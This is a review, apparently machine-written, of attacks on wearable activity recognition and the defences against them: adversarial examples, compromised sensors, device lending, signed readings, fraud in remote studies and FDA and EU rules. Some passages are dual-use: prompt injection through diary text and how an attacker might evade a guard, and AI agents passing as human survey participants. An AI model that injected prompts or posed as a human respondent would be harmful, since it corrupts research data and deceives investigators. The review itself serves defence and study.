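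The model's answer could also change when it loses useful data, even if those data were genuine. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained the model with randomly chosen readings missing and let it give high probabilities to several activities at once. They penalised it 20 times as heavily for omitting the true activity as for including a wrong one. Without the ankle data, the model should therefore still consider running possible if the person is really running, but not if the ankle data were false and the wrist and chest data point to sitting.

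The attacker in this study controlled one of three devices and knew the model in detail. The data came from MHEALTH, and volunteers 9 and 10 were again the test subjects. With suitable thresholds, the method missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged no more than 6% of clean windows.

It was less precise at identifying which device was compromised. It found 92% of the compromised sensors (recall 0.92), but about 28% of the sensors it flagged were intact (precision 0.72). A clinic that replaced every flagged device would replace many that worked properly.

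Once the system has identified a suspect device, it can ignore that device and continue with the others, with some loss of accuracy. The workshop slides describe a low-power method that replaces the missing readings with a fixed pattern, chosen so that the classifier still gives the right label. Each replacement uses less than 10 millijoules. On most of the datasets tested, that was about 98% less energy than a neural network needed to reconstruct the missing data.

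The method may be less useful for gestures that only one device can record. A wristband senses a hand moving to the mouth, but an ankle sensor provides almost no evidence either way. If the model treats smoking as possible whenever the wrist data are missing, it will accept false smoking data from the wristband. Otherwise, it will wrongly flag the wristband when the wearer does smoke.

### When one attacker controls every sensor

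Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if an attacker would have trouble falsifying them together. Suppose 10% of the records that reach a clinic are false. A second sensor agrees with the first in 95% of genuine records. If the attacker can change only the first sensor, the second agrees by chance in 5% of false records. Among records where both agree, the share that are false is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.006$$

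The check reduces the share of false records from 10% to 0.6%. If the attacker controls both sensors and always makes them agree, the 0.05 becomes 1 and the share is 10.5%. A record whose sensors agree is then slightly more likely to be false than it was before the check, because sensors sometimes disagree in genuine records.

Such control may take little effort, because the watch, chest band and ankle sensor may all send their data through one phone app, and anyone who compromises the app can change the data from all three. The preprint on compromised sensors groups sensors by shared risk, such as a connection to the same computer, to account for this problem. But if all the sensors belong to one group, removing that group leaves no data to compare.

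A patient can produce the same agreement without altering the software, by giving every device to a friend. Xin and colleagues' detector checks whether a signal mixes data from different people, so it would not flag one that comes entirely from the friend. It would also miss a patient who replaced an hour of smoking data with a copy of their own data from a smoke-free hour, because all the data would come from one person. A program that identifies the wearer might detect the friend's data but not the copied hour.

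Cai and Venkatasubramanian's detector has similar gaps. They excluded replays of the patient's own ECG from their threat model, and they did not test what happens when both signals come from one person other than the patient.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops yesterday's attack may fail once the attacker takes it into account. If $D$ is the suspicion score that a detector gives to a window, an informed attacker can look for a change that fools the recogniser and keeps the score low:

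$$\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon}\ J(x+\delta,\ y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. According to the preprint on compromised sensors, Carlini and colleagues tested existing detectors of adversarial examples in this way and found altered inputs that could evade every one.

Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection. Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe an outsider who can only query the system but could use its responses to train a substitute model, then compute the attack on the substitute. An app that immediately notifies users when it rejects a recording would give such an attacker the responses they need.

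Of these defences, only randomised smoothing has a guarantee that holds for every change smaller than $R$, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A fair test of adversarial training requires new attacks computed on the retrained model. Sah's blog post does not make clear whether the altered examples in the *Adar* test were computed on the retrained model or the original one.

The attackers in the sensor-comparison studies were only partly informed. In the artificial-ECG test, the attacker knew the patient's average heart rate and wave shapes but did not use the blood-pressure signal to time the false beats. Xin and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the systems that checked the data. In the study of compromised devices, the attacker trained on the model's output with all the sensors included and did not try to keep the outputs consistent when a device was left out.

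According to the preprint, an attacker cannot avoid that inconsistency, because the compromised device must change the answer for the attack to work. This argument is persuasive when the other sensors clearly contradict the false label. But an informed attacker could choose a label that the other sensors can't rule out, such as standing instead of sitting, and the study did not test this strategy.

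The defences from 2025 mostly deal with corrupted training data and misleading text. Mithsara and colleagues use a language model to find and correct false labels. Their attacker flips labels at random or between similar activities, such as sitting and standing, to evade ordinary checks for unusual data. Neither strategy is designed to deceive the language model. An informed attacker could test false labels on a similar model and submit only the ones that model accepted.

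An earlier defence by Singha and colleagues prioritises training examples whose labels seem reliable. They describe it as highly effective against their three kinds of label flipping. Those attacks account for how similar the gestures are, but not for how the defence decides which labels to trust.

Wang and colleagues built AegisAgent, a program that guards activity recognisers against misleading text. Their attacker has full knowledge of the recogniser, but a test against an informed attacker would also have to give the attacker knowledge of the guard. Someone who could query both might keep rewriting a diary entry until it passed the guard and still changed the recogniser's answer.

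Chathoth and Lee come closest to testing defences from the attacker's side. They found that existing backdoor defences worked less well on sensor data. Their generator computes a different change for each window, which probably helps it evade defences that search for one repeated trigger.

### Matching defences to attacks

A programme could combine several of these defences, but their false alarms would add up. Two detectors that each wrongly flagged 5% of clean windows would together flag nearly 10% if their errors were independent. The drawbacks listed without figures in the table are inferred from how each defence works.

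| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small computed changes similar to those used in training | 13.2% lower accuracy on clean data in *Adar*; slower training, but no extra battery use afterwards |
| Consistency training (Yang and colleagues) | Random noise and one-step computed changes to Wi-Fi signals | Extra computing during training |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change smaller than $R$ | Heavy battery use, and noise that may hide brief events |
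| Comparing ECG with blood pressure | A false ECG, if the blood-pressure signal is genuine | False alarms in 3.78% of three-second windows; a second sensor that runs continuously |
| Detecting spliced data (Xin and colleagues) | Other people's recordings mixed with the wearer's | Many false alarms if attacks are rare; extra computing on the device |
| Leaving out each device in turn | Computed changes through one compromised device | Up to 6% of clean windows flagged when it misses fewer than 3% of attacks; several devices and repeated classification |
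| Checking training labels | Label flipping | Loss of unusual but genuine examples, which could lead to missed events; no extra battery use afterwards |
| Guarding against misleading text (Wang and colleagues) | Prompt injection | Extra computing for each request, and possible rejection of honest diary entries |

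## Checking the wearer, the device and the behaviour

A record of a half-hour walk is evidence about a patient only if four things are true: the wearer is the person who enrolled, the watch was on that person's body, the data arrived as the device recorded them, and the person walked. Lending the watch to a friend breaks the first two conditions, and shaking a phone while sitting breaks the last. Neither changes the data after the device records them, so software that checks only for tampering would miss both.

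### Recognising the wearer

A password does little to stop patients from lending out the watch, because they can share the password too. Sriram, Shin and colleagues (2009), in *Activity-aware ECG-based Patient Authentication for Remote Health Monitoring*, proposed checking the wearer's heartbeat instead. The shape of an ECG trace varies between people, partly because their hearts and bodies differ in build. Exercise also changes the trace, so the researchers added an accelerometer to let the software account for the wearer's activity.

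At Dartmouth College, 17 volunteers wore a chest strap on a treadmill, and Sriram and colleagues trained and tested software to recognise each wearer on different days. From a single four-second window, the software accepted the right person about 80% of the time and somebody else 11% to 13% of the time. The researchers then combined the results from ten windows by vote and tested each volunteer against the person the software most easily confused with them. The software never accepted that person for 11 of the 17 volunteers, but did so 70% to 83% of the time for three others. A low average error rate therefore doesn't protect every patient's record equally, since an accomplice may happen to be a close match.

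Newer software does better, at least with hospital equipment. Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cardiac Features*, used ECGs from 1,651 adults who had taken exercise tests in Marseille. The equal error rate, where the software wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, was 1.0% when both recordings came from the same session and 5.6% when they came from different sessions, typically almost a year apart. For both results, the software combined eight ECG leads, or views of the heart. With the best single lead, which is closer to what a watch can record, the rate across sessions was 13.5%.

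A watch usually can't take an ECG unless the wearer touches it with the other hand, but it can measure the pulse continuously by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. *Know Me by My Pulse* (Shao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this signal could identify the wearer, using data from 26 young adults who rested, walked and talked. The software wrongly rejected the wearer in 11.77% of four-second windows and wrongly accepted someone else in 0.48%. Models trained only on people at rest failed when the wearer moved.

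The 0.48% doesn't show how often the software would accept a stranger. The software assigned each window to one of 26 people and was wrong about 12% of the time, which averages about 0.48% for each of the 25 other people. A patient's friend would probably not be among the people the software had learned to recognise.

The pulse becomes much harder to recognise as time passes. In *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (2025), Tang, Liu and colleagues report an equal error rate of 3.5%, but only after discarding about three quarters of the data as too poor. They also made new recordings of 32 people over five days. The best equal error rate was 26.1% one day after registration and 30.8% after four days, where random guessing would give 50%. A three-month programme would need far better results or would have to re-register patients repeatedly.

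Even a fairly good check produces mostly false alarms if few patients lend their devices. Suppose a programme checks 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have lent their device, and the check misses 5.6% of lenders and wrongly flags 5.6% of honest patients. It would catch about 19 of the 20 lenders but also flag about 55 honest patients. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to call the patient, but weak grounds for stopping a payment.

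Recognising the wearer also creates a privacy risk. Thiebaud and colleagues warn that an ECG can identify a person even after researchers remove the name. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) examines whether wrist movement during daily life can identify people in a US health survey with accelerometer data from more than 14,000 participants. If it can, a clinic that stores a patient's walking pattern could use it to find that patient in other datasets.

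### Whether the devices are on one body

*Recognizing whether sensors are on the same body* (Cornelius and Kotz, 2011) starts with a couple who accidentally go running in each other's fitness sensors, so each phone stores the other person's data. The researchers' solution was to put an accelerometer in every sensor and compare its movements with the phone's. When a person walks, each footfall jolts the whole body, so devices on the same body should register related movements.

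The software ignores the direction of each device and uses only the strength of the acceleration. It summarises this 15 times a second with seven features, such as the average and the spread, then measures how closely each feature from one device follows the same feature from the other. The measure is called coherence:

$$C_{xy}(f) = \frac{|S_{xy}(f)|^2}{S_{xx}(f)\,S_{yy}(f)}$$

Here $S_{xy}(f)$ measures how strongly signals $x$ and $y$ vary together at frequency $f$, and the terms in the denominator measure how strongly each varies by itself. Coherence is close to 1 when the signals are closely related at that frequency and close to 0 when they are not. A classifier learns from labelled pairs how much coherence is typical of two devices on the same body.

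Seven people walked for about 22 minutes each with sensors on the waist, wrists and ankles. With four to six seconds of data, the software was right 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A vote over 42 seconds raised accuracy by about 8%. Cornelius and Kotz recommend tuning such a system to reject doubtful pairs, because losing some data does less harm than putting another person's data in a health record.

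Checking that devices move together doesn't identify the wearer, so a patient could still pass by giving every device to a friend. The check is more useful alongside an ECG check. If the ECG from a chest strap matches the patient's, matching movement can show that the patient is wearing the wristband too. But the movement check works only while the wearer is walking, so it excludes some wheelchair users and leaves long periods unchecked for everyone else.

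Detecting whether anyone is wearing the device is easier. A simple method treats a long period without movement, often an hour or more, as time off the body. It can mistake deep sleep for removal, and it would miss a patient who took the device off for ten minutes to smoke. Skin temperature and pulse readings reveal removal sooner, but a pulse doesn't show who is wearing the device.

Cornelius and Kotz also describe a strap that completes an electrical circuit when fastened. A programme could check the wearer's identity at that moment and trust the result until the strap opens. One careful check each morning would annoy an honest patient much less than a check every few seconds, because any check might wrongly reject them.

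### Whether the data are unaltered

Digital signatures can protect readings after they leave the device. The watch holds a secret key, and the programme's server holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. For each block of readings, the watch computes

$$s = \operatorname{Sign}_k\big(H(r \,\|\, t \,\|\, n \,\|\, d)\big)$$

where $r$ is the readings, $t$ the time, $n$ a counter, $d$ the device's identity and $\|$ means joining them together. $H$ turns all of this into a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes, and $k$ is the secret key. If someone edits one reading on the phone or the server, the signature no longer matches.

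The counter prevents replay. Suppose the watch signs one block a minute, and Tuesday's smoke-free hour has blocks 4,001 to 4,060. If someone copies that data over the hour on Wednesday when the wearer smoked, the server receives block numbers it already has. Counters also help to explain missing data. A flat battery leaves a gap in the times but not in the numbering, while deleted blocks leave a gap in both. Blocks lost in transmission also leave a gap in both until the watch resends them.

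Some devices let their owners change the clock, so their time stamps can be wrong. To guard against this, the server can send a fresh random number that the watch must include in its next signed block. The watch could not have signed that block before the number arrived.

All of this depends on keeping the key secret, so manufacturers can store it in a separate chip that signs data but never releases the key. It is safer to sign readings inside the watch, close to the sensor. If the phone app sends the readings to the chip, a compromised app can change them first and obtain a valid signature on false data. Some secure chips can also sign a statement of which software the device is running, which helps the server refuse modified versions.

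A valid signature on step data does not prove that anyone walked. If a phone counts 900 steps in ten minutes while its owner sits and shakes it, the signature correctly shows that this phone produced those readings at that time and that nobody has changed them since. A longer key or a better chip would not prevent this, because the deception happens before the phone signs the data. The same is true when a friend wears the watch or when sound disturbs the motion sensor.

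A programme that pays for claims it hasn't checked can attract false ones. *Detection and Remediation of Malicious Actors for Studies Involving Remote Data Collection* (Bracken, Wolcott and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study of phone sensors that offered participants up to $90 over 12 weeks, though staff never met them. Fraudsters sent messages to the study's tracking system reporting surveys they had never uploaded. At one point, that system listed up to three times as many devices as the database of real uploads.

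The researchers fixed the worst of this without signatures. They calculated payments from the stored data instead of the reports, paid monthly to allow time for checks, and blocked reused devices. One rule excluded anyone who had sent surveys but no sensor data, including genuine participants whose app had failed. Bracken and colleagues identified many of these participants by messaging them through a system that hid their names, then paid them.

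### Whether the behaviour happened

A programme can check the behaviour itself by testing or observing some patients without warning. Suppose a patient fakes a reading every day for 14 days. Each day there is a 10% chance of a test, and the test detects a faked day 90% of the time. The chance of detection on any one day is 9%, so the chance of at least one detection is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10 \times 0.90)^{14} = 1 - 0.91^{14} \approx 0.73$$

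The programme would run an average of only 1.4 tests in those two weeks. The method is much weaker against occasional faking, with a 25% chance of catching a patient who fakes three days. That chance would reach 95% only if the patient kept faking for 32 days.

The calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the patient. If the 90% instead means that one patient in ten has a trick that always fools the test, the chance of catching a patient over 14 days falls to about 69%, and it cannot exceed 90% however long testing continues.

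Predictable tests are far less effective. If the patient knows that the programme tests every tenth day, he can behave well on that day and fake the other nine. The number of tests is almost the same, but the chance of detection falls to zero unless the test can reveal what happened on earlier days. A less obvious mistake is to promise exactly one test, on a random date, in every ten days. After the test, the patient knows that the rest of the period is safe, an average of 4.5 days out of ten. Deciding at random each day whether to test, even the day after a test, avoids this problem.

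Advance notice can also undermine a check, so the tuberculosis researchers in India arrived unannounced. Walking leaves no substance to test for, so staff would have to observe it. They could perhaps make a video call at a random moment when the watch reports a walk, since asking the patient to walk later would show only that he is able to.

Random tests can also harm honest people. If 1% of tests on honest patients give a false positive and each patient has a 10% chance of being tested on any day, an honest patient has about a 31% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. A second test, using a different method if possible, should come before any penalty.

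### Impostors and automated participants

Before any of these checks apply, a remote study may enrol someone who doesn't have the condition or who has already enrolled under another name. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a 2025 review in which 18 of 23 health studies that recruited online reported fraudulent responses. The 18 include any study that reported fraud, however little, so the share of false participants could be much lower.

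*Lessons Learned Identifying and Controlling Fraudulent Participation in Online Randomized Trials* (Siebers, Magane and colleagues, 2025) describes two linked trials for people with HIV, one on chronic pain and one on exercise that used a Fitbit. Participants could earn up to $480. In October 2023, a research assistant on a video call suspected that the participant was someone he or she had enrolled five days earlier, now wearing a wig. The team then found that ten of the 111 people enrolled across both trials were using phone carriers in Nigeria, although only US residents were eligible. Staff had already randomly assigned four of the ten to a treatment group.

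All ten were in the pain trial, which had 57 participants at the time. If they had stayed and the treatment had not affected their answers, the measured effect would have been 47/57 of its true size, and the trial would have needed about 47% more people to detect it.

The warning signs were useful but not conclusive. All ten impostors had given an area code and a postcode from different states, but so had 16 of the 101 other participants, so rejecting everyone with a mismatch would have removed more genuine people than impostors. The team instead used a checklist, video screening and, when in doubt, photo identification. Over the next year, it turned away 37 more people it judged to be fraudulent. Siebers and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people may have been genuine and that other impostors may have got through. Their final test, which checked for a foreign phone carrier, would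 miss an impostor living in the United States.

Requiring a phone call can put off many impostors. In one study that Hill, Hoel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flagged for Fraud*, 75 suspicious enquiries arrived after a public Facebook post, and 40 of those people stopped replying when they learned that they would have to take a screening call. But in another of the studies, three people who falsely claimed to be clinicians completed full interviews with their cameras off. The researchers became suspicious when the impostors' later survey answers contradicted what they had said in the interviews.

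Software can now fill in a questionnaire without a person. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people. Some agents ran on an ordinary but powerful desktop computer and cost only electricity to run, so low survey payments may not deter people from using them.

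These agents still seem uncommon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a preprint in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the work and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that chatbots could complete such surveys, objects that outside researchers can't test the detector. Many agents also make little effort to hide. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that controlled a web browser often identified themselves as AI.

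None of these tests involved a wearable. An agent can't move a wrist, so requiring signed readings from a device that the study posted to the participant should stop the easiest fraud. But a person could still wear the device and leave the questionnaires to an agent. In a smoking study, the agent might be asked whether each cigarette the sensor detected was real, and the researchers would be judging the sensor against invented answers.

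### Choosing checks in proportion

The table compares the burden each check places on honest people, who are presumably the majority. Where the studies above did not measure that burden, the entry is inferred from how the check works.

| Check | Burden | Privacy cost | Who may have difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo identification and a video call | A few minutes, usually once | Links a name and face to a diagnosis | People without identification or a good connection, or who fear stigma |
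| Recognition by heartbeat or movement | Little, apart from false alarms | A stored pattern that could identify the person elsewhere | People whose heart rhythm or way of walking changes |
| Same-body test | Several devices and regular walking | Movement data that may reveal activities | People who cannot walk |
| Wear detection | Almost none | A record of when the device comes off | People who keep still for long periods |
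| Signed readings | Almost none | A permanent link between readings and one device | People who own an unsupported device |
| Random tests or observation | An interruption at an inconvenient time | May reveal other substances, or the inside of a home | People with inflexible jobs or little privacy |

Asking for photo identification can affect who takes part. Siebers and colleagues worried that people with HIV would avoid a study if they knew it would check their identity, so staff asked for identification only when they had doubts. This spares most participants the check, but it depends on staff judgement, and one of the team's warning signs was an accent like those of earlier suspects. Asking everyone would be more even-handed but might drive more people away. Remote studies already exclude some people who lack good internet access, as *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in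 Qualitative Research* points out, and each extra video call adds to that barrier.

An app that only gives feedback probably needs just wear detection, so that unworn hours count as missing, and an easy way to correct mistakes. A user who fakes a walk mostly misleads themselves, so storing their heartbeat pattern to prevent this would be hard to justify. If the app starts to control something dangerous, such as an insulin dose, its readings need signatures even if no money is involved.

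A programme that pays for behaviour should also confirm at enrolment that each account belongs to a different, eligible person, have the device sign its readings, calculate payments from stored data and make some random checks. The number of checks can depend on the reward. In the earlier example, with a $200 penalty, a customer who lent his watch to his sister stopped profiting once the insurer had about a 24% chance of catching him. Without the penalty, the break-even point was 78%. If she wore the watch for every recorded run and each surprise video call had a 90% chance of catching the swap, the insurer would need an average of about 0.3 calls a year with the penalty, or one every three years, and about 1.7 a year without it.

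Pivotal trials, which regulators use to decide whether to approve a treatment, justify the heaviest checks because false readings could affect every later patient. Every participant should prove their identity before random assignment, with an alternative for people who lack documents. Researchers should keep the signed raw data and measure drug levels or another independent outcome at unpredictable times. They should test every group at the same rate, since checking one group more often would expose more of its false readings and could create a difference between treatments. If an impostor gets through, someone who doesn't know which treatment the impostor received should decide whether to exclude the data, using rules written before the trial began.

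## Validation, regulation and fair use

Before a company can use a wearable to judge a treatment in a trial, it has to show that the readings mean what it claims. In the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA's *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures* (2026) divides the evidence into three steps, using the example of a device that measures how long people with cardiovascular disease walk without stopping.

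The first step, verification, shows that the sensor measures a physical quantity correctly, for example that an accelerometer's readings match the true acceleration. Analytical validation shows that the software turns those readings into the right event or quantity in the patients who will use the device, for example by comparing its step count with an observer's. Clinical validation shows that the result reflects an aspect of health that matters to patients. If the result is the length of patients' walks, people with more severe disease should have shorter walks, and the walks should lengthen when patients or their doctors notice an improvement.

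The FDA expects stronger evidence when more depends on the measurement. If the measurement is the main outcome of a pivotal trial, the company should test it on new data from the intended patients, with performance limits set in advance. For an exploratory outcome, existing data may be enough.

A detector can pass all three steps with cooperative volunteers and still fail when wearers gain by deceiving it. Suppose a validated tracker has a specificity of 98%, meaning that it records no walking during 98% of sitting time. An insurer then starts paying for walking, and 5% of sitting time now comes from people who shake the tracker, which records 75% of that time as walking. In 1,000 hours of sitting, the 950 hours without shaking produce 19 hours of false walking, and the 50 hours with shaking produce about 38. Overall specificity falls only to about 94%, but cheaters account for two-thirds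 of the false walking.

The accelerometer in this example works correctly throughout, so repeating the verification would not reveal the deception. The deception might even make the tracker look clinically valid, because if a patient falsely reports feeling better and also fakes longer walks, the tracker's readings will agree with the patient's account.

Saeb and colleagues found a similar gap between honest and dishonest use in their phone experiment. The FDA lists many sources of error, including sensor noise, wrong placement, software updates and car rides counted as walking, but not deliberate deception.

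### A test with people who want to cheat

No regulator appears to require a test with wearers motivated to fool the device, but the earlier experiments suggest how to design one. For a wristband that detects pill-taking, researchers could recruit 60 people whose data the developers had never used, and keep the software unchanged during the test. At random times, they would ask each participant to take a harmless tablet normally, to make the wristband record a dose without swallowing a tablet, or to swallow one without the wristband recording it.

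Participants would earn money for each successful deception. The amount should be close to what a patient could gain in the real programme, because someone who gives up when $2 is at stake might persist for $400. They would see the same messages as a patient, so they could learn from a "dose recorded" notice. They would have perhaps 20 attempts at each kind of deception, and the researchers would report the last few separately, since patients in a long programme would have time to practise. Participants could use any method open to a patient, including lending the wristband or editing the record.

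The researchers would need an independent way to find out whether the participant swallowed the tablet, because the participant's own account would not be enough. Staff could watch and check each attempt without seeing what the wristband recorded. For attempts at home, the tablets could contain riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine glow under ultraviolet light.

The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as failure. They might require 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of people can get most of their false doses accepted by the end. If none of $n$ participants succeeds, the highest success rate $p$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

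$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With 60 participants, $p$ is about 4.9%. With 14, the number in the experiment by Saeb and colleagues, it is about 19%, so the wristband would miss the 10% limit even if nobody fooled it. Recording thousands of windows from each person would not help, because the question is how many people can find a trick. With 60 participants, the wristband could pass if one person succeeded, but would narrowly fail if two did.

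Even this limit could be too generous, because a successful trick can spread online. In a second round, the researchers could teach new participants the best trick from the first round and measure how often it works. They could publish the success rate and give the details only to the manufacturer.

The same test should also limit how often the wristband fails to record doses people really took, with separate limits for groups such as people with tremors and people who use their left hand. Otherwise, the wristband could pass the deception test by rejecting nearly everything.

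Smoking is harder to test because researchers should not pay people to smoke when they are trying to quit. They could instead recruit smokers who don't plan to quit and pay them for hiding cigarettes they would have smoked anyway.

### US rules for trials and devices

FDA's *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations* (2023) covers any digital technology that collects data remotely in a trial of a medical product, even an ordinary activity bracelet that is not legally a medical device. It recommends that sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, control who can use the technology or enter information, where feasible. It also recommends that they train participants not to share the technology and plan for people who don't use it as directed. These recommendations would cover a participant who lends out a watch, although the guidance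 does not discuss cheating for a reward.

Under the guidance, FDA treats the data in the first permanent electronic database as the original record, and doesn't plan to inspect each device if the data reached that database securely. If a compromised phone app changed the readings before uploading them, an inspector would find the altered version in the database. Digital signatures created on the watch would help reveal the change.

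Many consumer trackers receive no FDA review before they go on sale. In *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, FDA states that it does not intend to check whether low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle meet its requirements for medical devices. The policy covers an app that tracks calories to help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but not if its maker intends the calorie record to guide insulin doses. FDA warns that a product's being covered does not show that it is safe or effective, so an insurer that pays customers for their steps has to judge the tracker's accuracy itself.

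For medical devices with software, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on February 3, 2026, recommends that manufacturers work out how someone might attack the device, test its security, protect its code and data, and log suspicious events. It also explains section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. According to Med Device Guide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026), the law requires manufacturers to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security and to list the device's software components.

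These measures make it harder to tamper with the app or radio link, but they do little about a patient who gives the watch to a friend.

FDA published draft guidance on medical devices with AI on January 7, 2025, according to BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The draft lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider. FDA put the final version on the lower-priority part of its guidance list for fiscal 2026. The agency was still reviewing comments in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive, and does not appear to have issued a final version since.

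Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that developers should validate AI algorithms in the population that will use them. For a detector that controls payments, that population includes people with a reason to cheat, and testing only unpaid volunteers would arguably leave some of them out.

FDA has also begun to consider devices built around generative AI, which could include an assistant that reads a patient's diary and sensor data. The discussion paper it issued on August 18, 2026 is neither guidance nor policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

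Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) describes FDA guidance on apps that drug companies supply with a prescription drug, such as one paired with an inhaler. The guidance deals with when an app's content counts as drug labelling, so it would not cover how to detect a faked dose.

### The trial standard and the EU AI Act

Regulators in many countries use E6, a standard for running trials published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH adopted the third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025, and FDA published it that September. FDA's 2023 guidance on digital technologies still refers to the previous version.

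Under E6(R3), sponsors should validate their computer systems, control who has access and keep audit trails that show who changed a record and when. They should also decide in advance how participants will be excluded from an analysis, and document the reason for each exclusion. An audit trail could reveal that an employee deleted a recorded cigarette, but not that a friend wore the participant's watch.

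Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with manipulation most directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use or output. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

It is less clear whether this covers a deceptive wearer. A patient who shakes their own tracker is probably not an unauthorised third party, but shaking could count as an input designed to make the model fail. The article also requires the system to be resilient to errors that arise when people interact with it. Regulators will have to decide how far these duties extend to ordinary cheating.

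The high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. A consumer tracker that only gives feedback would normally fall outside it, and the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as insurance pricing, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

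| Rule | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| FDA on digital technologies in trials | Sponsors and investigators testing drugs, biological products or medical devices | Recommendation |
| FDA on general wellness products | Makers of low-risk wellness products | Enforcement policy; a separate law excludes some wellness software from the definition of a medical device |
| FDA on device cybersecurity | Makers of medical devices with software | Recommendation, except for the duties in section 524B, which apply to devices that can connect to the internet |
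| FDA on AI-enabled device software | Makers of medical devices with AI | Draft recommendation |
| ICH E6(R3) | Sponsors and investigators in trials meant for regulators | Recommendation in the US; EU law tells sponsors to take ICH standards into account |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Rules for doubtful readings

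A trial needs separate rules for missing, suspicious and contradicted readings. A reading is missing if the participant did not wear the device or the data never arrived. It is suspicious if a check suggests a problem, such as a pulse that does not match the wearer's. It is contradicted if independent evidence shows it is wrong. The rules must also specify the period each test covers.

The FDA recommends that the protocol and statistical analysis plan define events that could affect the data, such as participants not using the device as directed, and describe how the researchers will handle them. The trial should collect data in the same way in every group and include sensitivity analyses, which repeat the main calculation under different assumptions.

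The choice between these rules can change a trial's result. Suppose a trial pays 100 smokers to quit and compares them with 100 unpaid smokers, and everyone has a complete record. The wristbands show 40 smoke-free people in the paid group and 20 in the unpaid group. Breath tests contradict eight of the 40 records and one of the 20. Another 12 of the 40 and three of the 20 are suspicious.

| Rule | Smoke-free, paid | Smoke-free, unpaid | Difference in percentage points |
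|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every record | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Count contradicted records as smoking | 32% | 19% | 13 |
| Count contradicted and suspicious records as smoking | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Exclude people with contradicted or suspicious records | 25% | 17% | 8 |

The first two differences would be statistically significant under an ordinary test for comparing two percentages, but the last two would not. Researchers who chose a rule after seeing these results could report either a success or a failure.

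The second rule is probably the best choice for the main analysis, because it uses the breath tests without treating suspicion as proof. The researchers should then report how much the suspicious records could matter. If all 12 in the paid group were false and all three in the unpaid group were true, the difference between the groups would be one percentage point. In the opposite case, it would be 16 points. This range would show readers that the trial had not settled the question.

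Excluding people from the main analysis is usually a poor choice because it undoes part of the randomisation. In the example, it removes 20 people from the paid group and four from the unpaid group, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. The researchers should still keep the excluded readings so that others can check the decision.

Missing readings need the same care. A trial might count only days when the participant wore the band for at least ten hours, and treat all other days as missing, not smoke-free. Many smoking trials count participants with missing data as smokers, which is unfair to an honest person whose band broke. Researchers can instead calculate how many participants with missing data in the paid group would have to be smoking for the benefit to disappear, then consider whether that number is plausible.

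Researchers should also distinguish false readings from real changes in a participant's life. The FDA's example is someone who starts using a cane during a trial that measures activity. The walking data are still correct, but the researchers have to decide whether the treatment effect they want to estimate should include walking with a cane.

A software update can also look like a change in participants' honesty when their behavior is the same, for example if the new version flags twice as many readings. FDA recommends that sponsors log each update, check whether the measurements have changed, and decide how to handle any difference before they learn who received which treatment.

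### Why a flag is weak grounds for punishment

Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients deceive their devices, and a check identifies deceivers with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. It would flag 42 of the 50 deceivers, miss the other eight, and flag 152 of the 950 honest patients. Only 42 of the 194 flags, about 22%, would be correct.

These rates are illustrative. The 84% matches the best accuracy in the experiment by Saeb and colleagues, but their classifier labelled walking and sitting, not dishonesty.

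A better check would help, but it would have to be extremely accurate to justify a penalty by itself. Its specificity would have to be about 99.8% for 95% of flags to be correct at the same sensitivity.

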